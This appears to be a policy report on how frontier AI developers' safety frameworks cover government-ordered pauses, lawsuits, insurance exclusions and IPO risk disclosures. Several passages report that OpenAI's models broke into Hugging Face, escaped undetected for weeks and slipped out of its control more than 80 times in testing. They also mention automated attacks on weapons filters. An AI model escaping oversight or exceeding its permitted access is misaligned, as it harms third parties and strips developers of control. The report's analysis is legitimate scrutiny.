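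Two other bills would give the government a way to shut models down. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would make state transparency rules federal and add an emergency shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to cut off a model or its customers on request or in a crisis. He puts its maximum fine at around $20 million a day and notes that a company might choose to pay that to keep a model on sale. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the fine would take roughly a ninth of it. Neither bill orders a pause, but a company that had built the switch could hardly claim to be unable to stop.

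Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so this power threatens European sales much more than training.

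| Measure | What it could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Access by foreigners, and in practice by everyone | In force; used in June |
| EU AI Act | Sales of a model in the EU | In force since August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running a model, or customers' access to it | Bill with sponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act | Models, in an emergency | Bill with sponsors from both parties |
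| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI systems building better ones | Casar's priority for the next Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development, then superintelligence for good | Bill from Sanders and Casar |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats are also divided. Some want to freeze data centre construction, while others worry about losing a race with China.

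Trump has shown little interest in a general halt. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late September he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that relies on voluntary internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A statutory pause before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless a serious accident changes minds. Another sudden order against one company looks much more likely, because the administration needs no new law to issue one.

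### Developers who want to slow down together

Some leaders of AI developers have spoken in favour of a joint slowdown. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said something similar in February. Both statements appear in the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from the Office of Senator Sanders.

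In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and society can keep up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Checking is the hard part because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but doesn't propose answers.

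The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, a pause is much less urgent, though the June order shows that a government can act on much less dramatic fears.

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown. They wrote that each company and country faces intense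 competitive pressure not to slow down on its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Asked in Washington whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he said he wouldn't use that word.

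In September the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development without waiting for the federal government. They wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The same month, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would certainly benefit the leader, but that is a reason to put a government in charge of the slowdown rather than to reject it.

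By late 2026 the discussion had turned to what to measure. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular skills. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that a limit based on it has drawbacks that a full system would have to make up for. One difficulty is that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, so a model could become far more capable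 without crossing the limit.

All of these are requests for others to act, or promises that depend on others acting. A developer can sincerely want a coordinated pause without knowing how it would get through one. *When AI builds itself* is graded "conditional" for a coordinated pause because it includes a trigger (verified pauses by others) and a response, but no decision-maker or payer. It has no plan for a halt that a government imposes on Anthropic whether or not anyone else stops. By November Amodei was calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while still arguing for a slower pace. He may be right that a pause is undesirable, but developers would still need a plan for one, just as banks have to write living wills in case they fail.

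### Six months without training

Suppose Congress bars American developers from training frontier models for six months, starting next Monday, but lets them keep selling the models they have. None of the five frameworks appears to mention such an order, so the test is whether their existing promises would cover the problems it caused.

Anthropic's computing commitments, spread evenly, come to about $22.5 billion for half a year. Its revenue over the same period, at the third quarter's rate, would be about $33.9 billion. That would cover the computing as long as revenue fell by less than a third, though the company would also have to pay its staff and other expenses. It could let its expensive short-term computing deals lapse, but the cheaper multi-year contracts would keep running.

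A developer ordered to pause could also use its idle chips for something else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a developer that cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Companies would log every job in a database, and auditors would check the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Anthropic published its own computing allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would expect the figures to shift under coordinated pacing. This is a start on a plan, but the extra capacity for customers earns money only if they want to use an ageing model more.

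They might not want it for long. American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and in early December the best free model was 93 days behind the best closed one. If the free models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up after about three months and be ahead for the rest of the halt. If they depend on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the damage would be smaller. A plan would therefore be most useful on finance, which the frameworks don't cover.

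The safeguards promised for existing models would be least affected by a halt to training, because most of them apply for as long as the company offers the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, would continue.

Safety research is harder to exempt from a halt, because much of it involves training. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to sale partly by training a better filter. A broadly written halt could have made that fix illegal and left the original flaw unfixed for six months. Dean and Larsen propose a way to separate capabilities research from other research, and lawmakers would need to make the same distinction. The frameworks don't list the kinds of training a company would need to continue to keep its current models safe.

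The developer would have hundreds of highly paid staff with no models to train. It could lay them off or lend them to safety teams, and some might leave for competitors abroad. Anthropic gained some experience of moving staff to safety work during its November pause, but its chief executive chose to do that, and nothing in the scaling policy would require the company to do it again. The June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, possibly including people who worked on the safeguards, a problem that a training halt might not cause.

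| Developer | Closest text in its framework | Grade for an ordered halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delays it imposes on itself; ASL-3 protections that continue regardless | Omitted |
| OpenAI | Its own halt at a Critical threshold | Omitted |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards at critical capability levels | Omitted |
| Meta | Its own decision to stop developing a model | Omitted |
| xAI | Its own temporary shutdown of a dangerous system | Omitted |

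Anthropic's rating would rise to "mentioned" if it covered all the company's public texts, because the company has discussed the June order at length and accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

A government could plausibly order a halt, at least at a single company. The case for calling the frameworks' omission of this a blind spot is stronger for safety research than for money. The frameworks commit developers to keeping safeguards working, and a ban on training could prevent that from the first day, however rich the company was. The financial case is weaker than it was for free models, because a developer that can still sell its products can pay for safeguards for some months, and Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have other income.

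### Whether the plan should be private

A developer could reply that all this belongs in a private business continuity file. Most companies plan for strikes, fires and lost suppliers without publishing the details. Publishing this plan, like publishing a plan for running out of money, could alarm suppliers and employees. Publishing proof that the developer could survive a six-month halt would also make it easier for Congress to order one, though companies are less likely to mention this reason.

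The first part of the reply is convincing for staff and finance. The political damage is a good reason for the company to keep quiet, but lawmakers deciding whether to order a halt would want that information. The events of June also give outsiders a rare hint of what the private files contain. Anthropic could switch off its best models within hours, which takes some preparation. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so any plan it had for export controls on its models lacked the tool needed to keep its American customers connected.

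Keeping plans for a pause private makes the least sense for safety research. Officials drafting a halt would need to know which training runs keep existing models safe, or they might ban those runs along with the rest. Anthropic could publish a page listing the filters it must be able to retrain, the tests it must be able to run and the person in charge of both, without revealing anything about its finances.

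## Lawsuits, liability rules and harm no insurer will cover

Courts can also order a developer to stop work. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The lawsuit also demands damages and fines, so one case could cost OpenAI money and stop the work it would rely on to earn that money back.

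Unlike free competition and government pauses, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm) is a threat that a developer can reduce by making its models less dangerous. The strength of that incentive depends on the kind of liability.

### What each kind of liability would cost

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Skipping an affordable safeguard is strong evidence against the developer.

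Product liability concerns the product's design more than the company's conduct. In a typical American case, the victim shows that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Product liability applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a product, which American courts haven't settled. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

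Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if nobody proves it was at fault. American courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. Lawyers often call product liability strict as well, though a victim who claims a product was badly designed may have to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case.

Penalties for breaking an AI statute go to the government and apply even if no one was hurt. States can also sue under older consumer protection and public nuisance laws and seek a penalty for each violation, the surrender of profits and court orders.

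An example with invented numbers shows the differences. Suppose a model contributes to 1,000 serious injuries a year, each worth $2 million in compensation. A new safeguard would cost $250 million a year and prevent half of the injuries.

| Kind of liability | Assumption | Cost per year | Saved by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 10% of victims prove carelessness | $200 million | $100 million |
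| Product liability | 30% prove a defective design | $600 million | $300 million |
| Strict liability | All prove that the model caused the harm | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| AI statute | 20 violations at $1 million each | $20 million | Nothing |
| Suit by a state | 100,000 violations at $10,000 each | $1 billion | $500 million, if violations fall by half |

The $250 million safeguard pays for itself under product liability, strict liability and the state's suit. It doesn't under negligence, even if buying it would persuade every court that the developer had been careful, because the developer would owe only $200 million without it. This assumes that most victims fail to prove carelessness. Many more would win if courts decided that any careful company would spend $250 million to prevent $1 billion of harm.

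None of these rules works well when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose a disaster costing $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. On average, that costs the public $100 million a year. A developer with $30 billion to lose faces an average cost of only $30 million, because it can't pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on removing the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Governments often deal with it by making insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, but that only works if an insurer is willing to sell the policy.

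### The suits of 2026

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten-count complaint names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, 2026). Florida seeks damages, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The claims rest partly on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT at length, and on the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025.

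The penalty depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 1,000 harmful conversations, the maximum would be $10 million. If it counted a million Floridians whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the maximum would be $10 billion.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled consumers about the product's safety. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. OpenAI replied that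 it has age-specific protections many rivals lack and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

Meta's experience gives some idea of the possible cost. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta can pay it out of advertising profits, but a developer still making losses would have to raise the money from investors or cut spending.

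California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about the break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed that company rather than OpenAI's users. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had been escaping for weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

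California calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted on their own, because a California statute, AB 316, has barred that defence since January. Nuisance claims can be expensive. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle one that Californian cities and counties had brought over lead paint.

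Four non-profits have sued all the main AI developers in a single case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs want a court order and no compensation, so the case resembles a threatened pause more than a claim for money.

Dozens of private suits against OpenAI seek compensation for harm to users or their victims. Plaintiffs filed seven together in California in November 2025, with claims including wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). California's courts have since consolidated cases of this kind. In March 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a separate case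 over a murder-suicide so that the consolidated cases could go first, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

OpenAI has set out its main defences in three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also invoked free speech, a defence that one victim's widow disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, so OpenAI can't count on winning its argument that ChatGPT isn't a product.

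| Suit | Filed | What the plaintiffs want | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Penalties, damages, profits, court orders | Back in state court; request to restrict new models made in September |
| Private suits in California | From 2025 | Mainly compensation | Many consolidated in state court |
| Florida State shooting | By October 2026 | Compensation | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits |
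| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | Penalties, damages, court orders | Newly filed |
| Four non-profits | November 2026 | Court order | Newly filed |
| California | 16 November 2026 | Penalties, profits, court orders | Newly filed |

It took months just to settle which court should hear Florida's case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Large judgments may therefore be years away, although an early order to change a product could come much sooner.

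### What insurers have stopped covering

Most business policies used not to mention AI, so a company could argue that its ordinary cover included AI accidents. Insurers call this "silent AI", and the law firm Fenwick's guide *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how new exclusions are ending it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which removes cover for almost any use or development of AI.

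The exclusions are spreading through both general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and professional liability policies, which cover losses from faulty work. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked for them. Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist, says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it, and that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing these risks, so she benefits if insurers think the current evidence is poor.

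John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a blanket AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage, which seem inevitable when so much ordinary work involves AI. If a company's chatbot drafts an advertisement and an employee adds a false claim to it, the insurer and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the loss arose from AI.

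Insurers have good reason to worry about AI because one flaw can harm many of their customers at once. They can usually pay for a fire because most of their other customers' buildings don't burn at the same time. But if 10,000 companies use the same model and a flaw costs each of them $1 million on the same day, the claims total $10 billion. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

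Most of the new exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than the companies that develop it, but they could still hurt developers indirectly. A hospital that has lost its cover might stop using the model for risky work, or might ask the developer to promise to pay for any losses. If the developer agreed, it would take on a risk that insurers had refused.

### Compensation in the five frameworks

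None of the five safety frameworks appears to mention compensation for victims, liability insurance or a reserve for claims. The omission is most striking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Developer | Grade for liability | Closest text in its framework | Suits described above |
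|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Omitted | Risk reports explain why benefits justify the remaining risk | Non-profits |
| OpenAI | Omitted | Severe harm defined partly in dollars | All of them |
| Google DeepMind | Omitted | Safeguards for dangerous capabilities | Non-profits |
| Meta | Omitted | Limits on models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Non-profits |
| xAI | Omitted | Expected benefits weighed against risks | Non-profits |

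A framework for preventing harm can reasonably leave out ordinary injury claims, which the legal department can handle as it would in any other company. The case for leaving out a judgment big enough to consume the budget for safeguards is weaker, because the company would still have dangerous models to guard. If a court also ordered changes to those models, somebody would have to decide which safety promises still applied. This future is plausible for OpenAI, which now faces ten states in court.

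The companies may have private plans. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, because insurers wouldn't sell enough cover.

### A shield for companies that publish their plans

Developers have been more open about liability with legislators. OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". Fortune (2026) describes these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

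The shield applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and transparency reports. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026, and it was still in committee in April, according to PPC Land. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology widely available and avoiding inconsistent state rules.

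Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of US state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates slightly, since reckless developers would still have to pay, but the bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness in the disasters that safety frameworks exist to prevent. The threshold would also have an odd effect, because victims' families could sue for negligence if a careless developer's model killed 99 people but would have to prove recklessness if it killed 100.

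There is a reasonable argument for some limit on liability, because a claim for hundreds of billions of dollars would bankrupt almost any developer and leave most victims with little. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, where insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the operators of nuclear plants owe, but requires them to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together now provide roughly $16 billion. The Illinois bill would limit developers' liability without requiring them to buy insurance or pay into a fund for victims.

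Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower exchange in Congress in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish technical details. In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Anthropic asked legislators to rely more on liability after a catastrophe. It also asked them to let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. A poor plan would then count against the company, whereas the Illinois bill rewards publication.

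Both companies' positions fit their interests to some extent. OpenAI faces far more lawsuits. Anthropic presents itself to customers as the careful developer, so it might expect to do well when courts compare safety plans. Anthropic's position is still more costly, because it would leave the company open to claims that the bill would have blocked.

### Why a lawyer may advise silence

A plaintiff can compare a company's conduct with its written promises. American courts often let a jury see a company's safety policy as evidence of what reasonable care required, though breaking the policy doesn't automatically prove negligence. Some judges worry that this punishes companies for setting high standards. California takes this approach against OpenAI, alleging that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and its secure testing environments.

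Plaintiffs can also use a developer's honest warnings about danger against it. The four non-profits base much of their case on the defendants' own warnings about catastrophe, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

SB 53 adds to the legal risk because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. A large developer also can't mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but a company might still have to persuade a court that the exemption applied.

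In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. More precise wording would have made one side's argument much weaker, and a lawyer who couldn't predict which side would lose out might well prefer to keep the wording ambiguous.

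A promise to compensate victims would be especially awkward. If OpenAI announced a $2 billion reserve for people whose computers its agents attacked, plaintiffs could argue that it had expected the attacks and gone ahead anyway, and they would know roughly how much to ask for. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, so announcing a reserve for a particular case could look like admitting that it expects to lose.

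Mentioning insurance is less legally risky than mentioning a reserve, because the federal rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using a defendant's liability insurance to prove negligence. California has a similar rule. The legal argument therefore explains why a framework would leave out a reserve much better than it explains why none of the five mentions insurance.

The opposite advice is also plausible, because a company that sets a precise standard and keeps records showing it was met can give a jury good evidence of reasonable care. Vague assurances offer less protection than they seem to, since California is attacking OpenAI's general claims about robust monitoring and secure testing. Anthropic's 2024 request makes most sense if the company thought a good safety plan would help it in court.

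Precise promises help most when a company is confident that it can keep them. Anthropic can check whether it has a filter against biological weapons, but it can't know whether it could pay for a disaster of unknown size. A cautious lawyer could therefore approve a detailed passage on filters and delete one on compensation.

### What legal caution would look like

If lawyers are responsible for the silence, the companies should still be estimating likely claims in private, looking for insurance and lobbying for limits on liability. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill and its reported interest in a reserve both fit this explanation. If the cause is motivated ignorance, executives would avoid making such estimates because the results might be unwelcome. Public documents rarely show whether a company has made these estimates, but a court can order it to hand over internal papers, so the current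 suits may eventually provide better evidence.

Fear of injury claims also can't explain both gaps in the frameworks, which leave out free models as completely as they leave out compensation. A paragraph about how OpenAI would pay for safeguards if free models took its customers would do little to help an injured user's lawsuit. Securities law restricts what Anthropic may say while it is selling shares, but its framework left out these subjects long before the company filed to go public.

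A change in the law would help show whether a company hasn't published a compensation plan because of legal advice or because it has avoided the question. If a state promised that courts wouldn't treat a published plan as an admission of fault, a company that already had one could release it quickly, while a company that had avoided the question would have nothing ready.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be an earlier test. If lawyers strongly influence the new text, OpenAI will probably make its assurances about monitoring and secure testing narrower or more exact, because California is using those assurances against it. The motivated ignorance explanation gives no particular reason to expect those passages to change.

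## What roadmaps promise and what prospectuses warn of

A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. A lawyer who would delete a paragraph about compensation from a safety framework might well insist on one in a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed on 26 October 2026, has about 94 pages of risks, including government orders, cheaper products copied from its models, and disasters too expensive to insure. The public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated a week earlier, contains no plan for any of them.

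### Anthropic's roadmap and its record

Anthropic intends the roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline should make separate departments work together. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy says the goals should be "ambitious, yet achievable".

According to Anthropic (2026), five of its goals were open in late October. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help. By the same date, it wants central records of its critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models. It aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July. The other two goals are to write papers for governments, one on giving outside evaluators deeper access and one on controlling the pace of AI development.

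Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the company graded the goals it has closed.

| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Inventory and rough costs for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
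| Policy proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Systematic checks that Claude's training and behaviour fit its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Beat bug bounty participants at getting around weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

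The filter goal has the strongest evidence. Anthropic tested its automated system on 24 combinations, pairing each of eight questions from the bug bounty with each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic evaluated its own system, but it had announced the comparison in February and the result wasn't close.

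Anthropic marked two other goals more generously. The secure research environment was supposed to include matching physical security, but Anthropic mostly left that out in favour of other work. It also retired the constitution goal more than two weeks after the deadline, while admitting that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. It had a sensible reason for dropping a routine check of training data, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Still, an outside examiner might have judged the "retired" work to be only "partly met".

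When the roadmap first appeared, Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic calls the goals public but doesn't treat them as commitments. Anthropic has since met most of the goals near their dates and logged the changes, which is a better record than his complaint suggests. But it chose goals it thought it could reach, and none of them required it to give up a sale.

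The roadmap includes contingency plans for some possible futures, such as one in which models could greatly help expert-backed teams make new biological weapons. All of these plans depend on what the models can do rather than on what the company earns.

Anthropic adjusts the roadmap when its business grows. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. The roadmap has no matching passage on which goals the company would keep if it had to shrink. In May Anthropic had already postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months to put people and resources into other security work. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, so a bad year would presumably force harder choices.

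The redacted parts of the roadmap could contain a plan for a business downturn. Anthropic says it redacts partly to protect intellectual property and to keep attackers from learning about its defences. Neither reason would justify redacting a sentence such as "we will fund these three projects first".

### OpenAI's dates for automating research

OpenAI's best-known target dates are for capability, not safety. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced internal goals of having an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail, but the public should know what it was attempting. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had met the first goal in September. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it did, because "intern" has no agreed definition.

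The second goal may conflict with OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. A model that can fully automate AI research, for example by acting as a superhuman research scientist, reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement, which triggers the framework's rule for stopping. An automated researcher only as good as OpenAI's staff might stay below the threshold, but probably not for long. OpenAI has set a date for this goal but not for the safeguards that would let it continue if that rule were triggered.

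Altman has been unusually direct about commercial failure. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested government support for its borrowing, he wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail, and other companies would continue to serve customers.

This is a reasonable answer for taxpayers and customers, but it does not address who would guard OpenAI's model weights during a bankruptcy. Commercial failure is graded "mentioned" here, on the scale used for the frameworks, because Altman names it but gives neither a trigger nor a plan for the safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have published no roadmap comparable to Anthropic's, so this assessment largely does not apply to them.

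### What the law requires of a risk factor

A risk factor is a passage in a securities filing that describes what could make an investment lose value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the risk factor section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's section is about six times as long as the 15-page threshold.

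A prospectus's list of risks is long mainly because of section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a serious misstatement or omission in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Because a missing warning could cost the company billions of dollars and an extra one adds only a paragraph, lawyers include almost every risk they can think of.

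Companies must also avoid describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Shareholders have sued two of the five developers' groups over this. In 2024, after an appeals court let the case proceed, Alphabet settled for $350 million a suit accusing it of hiding a flaw in its Google+ social network while referring shareholders to old warnings about security. Facebook, now Meta, was sued for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had.

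The law doesn't require a company to explain in its risk factors section what it would do about any of these risks. SEC staff often ask companies to remove reassuring phrases from that section, because a promised remedy can make a danger look smaller than it is. A company with an excellent plan for a halt might therefore publish the same warning as one with no plan.

Other parts of a prospectus come closer to planning. Management must discuss whether the company can raise enough cash to meet its known obligations over the next year and beyond. But this discussion is meant to show whether the company can pay its bills, and safety work appears in it only as an expense.

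Risk factors can still be informative. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors named particular people, places, organisations and amounts. An account of a real incident is therefore better evidence of candour than the length of the risk section.

### What Anthropic tells investors

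Anthropic first submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026. The public version is 335 pages long. CBS News counts 93 pages of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), while other outlets count 94. The warnings below come from journalists' and analysts' accounts of those pages.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes repeated attempts to copy its models, including by sending them systematic queries. Such copying could let competitors sell similar abilities for less, without Anthropic's safety controls. The warning covers only copying, but a developer of open-weight models could also catch up through its own research, as Moonshot says it did.

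Investors had heard about the wider problem elsewhere. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early Anthropic investor said that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, said some open-source models were as good without the cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, too deeply into their systems to replace it easily. If PitchBook is right, Anthropic's revenue would fall slowly after free models caught up, giving the company time to decide which safeguards to keep.

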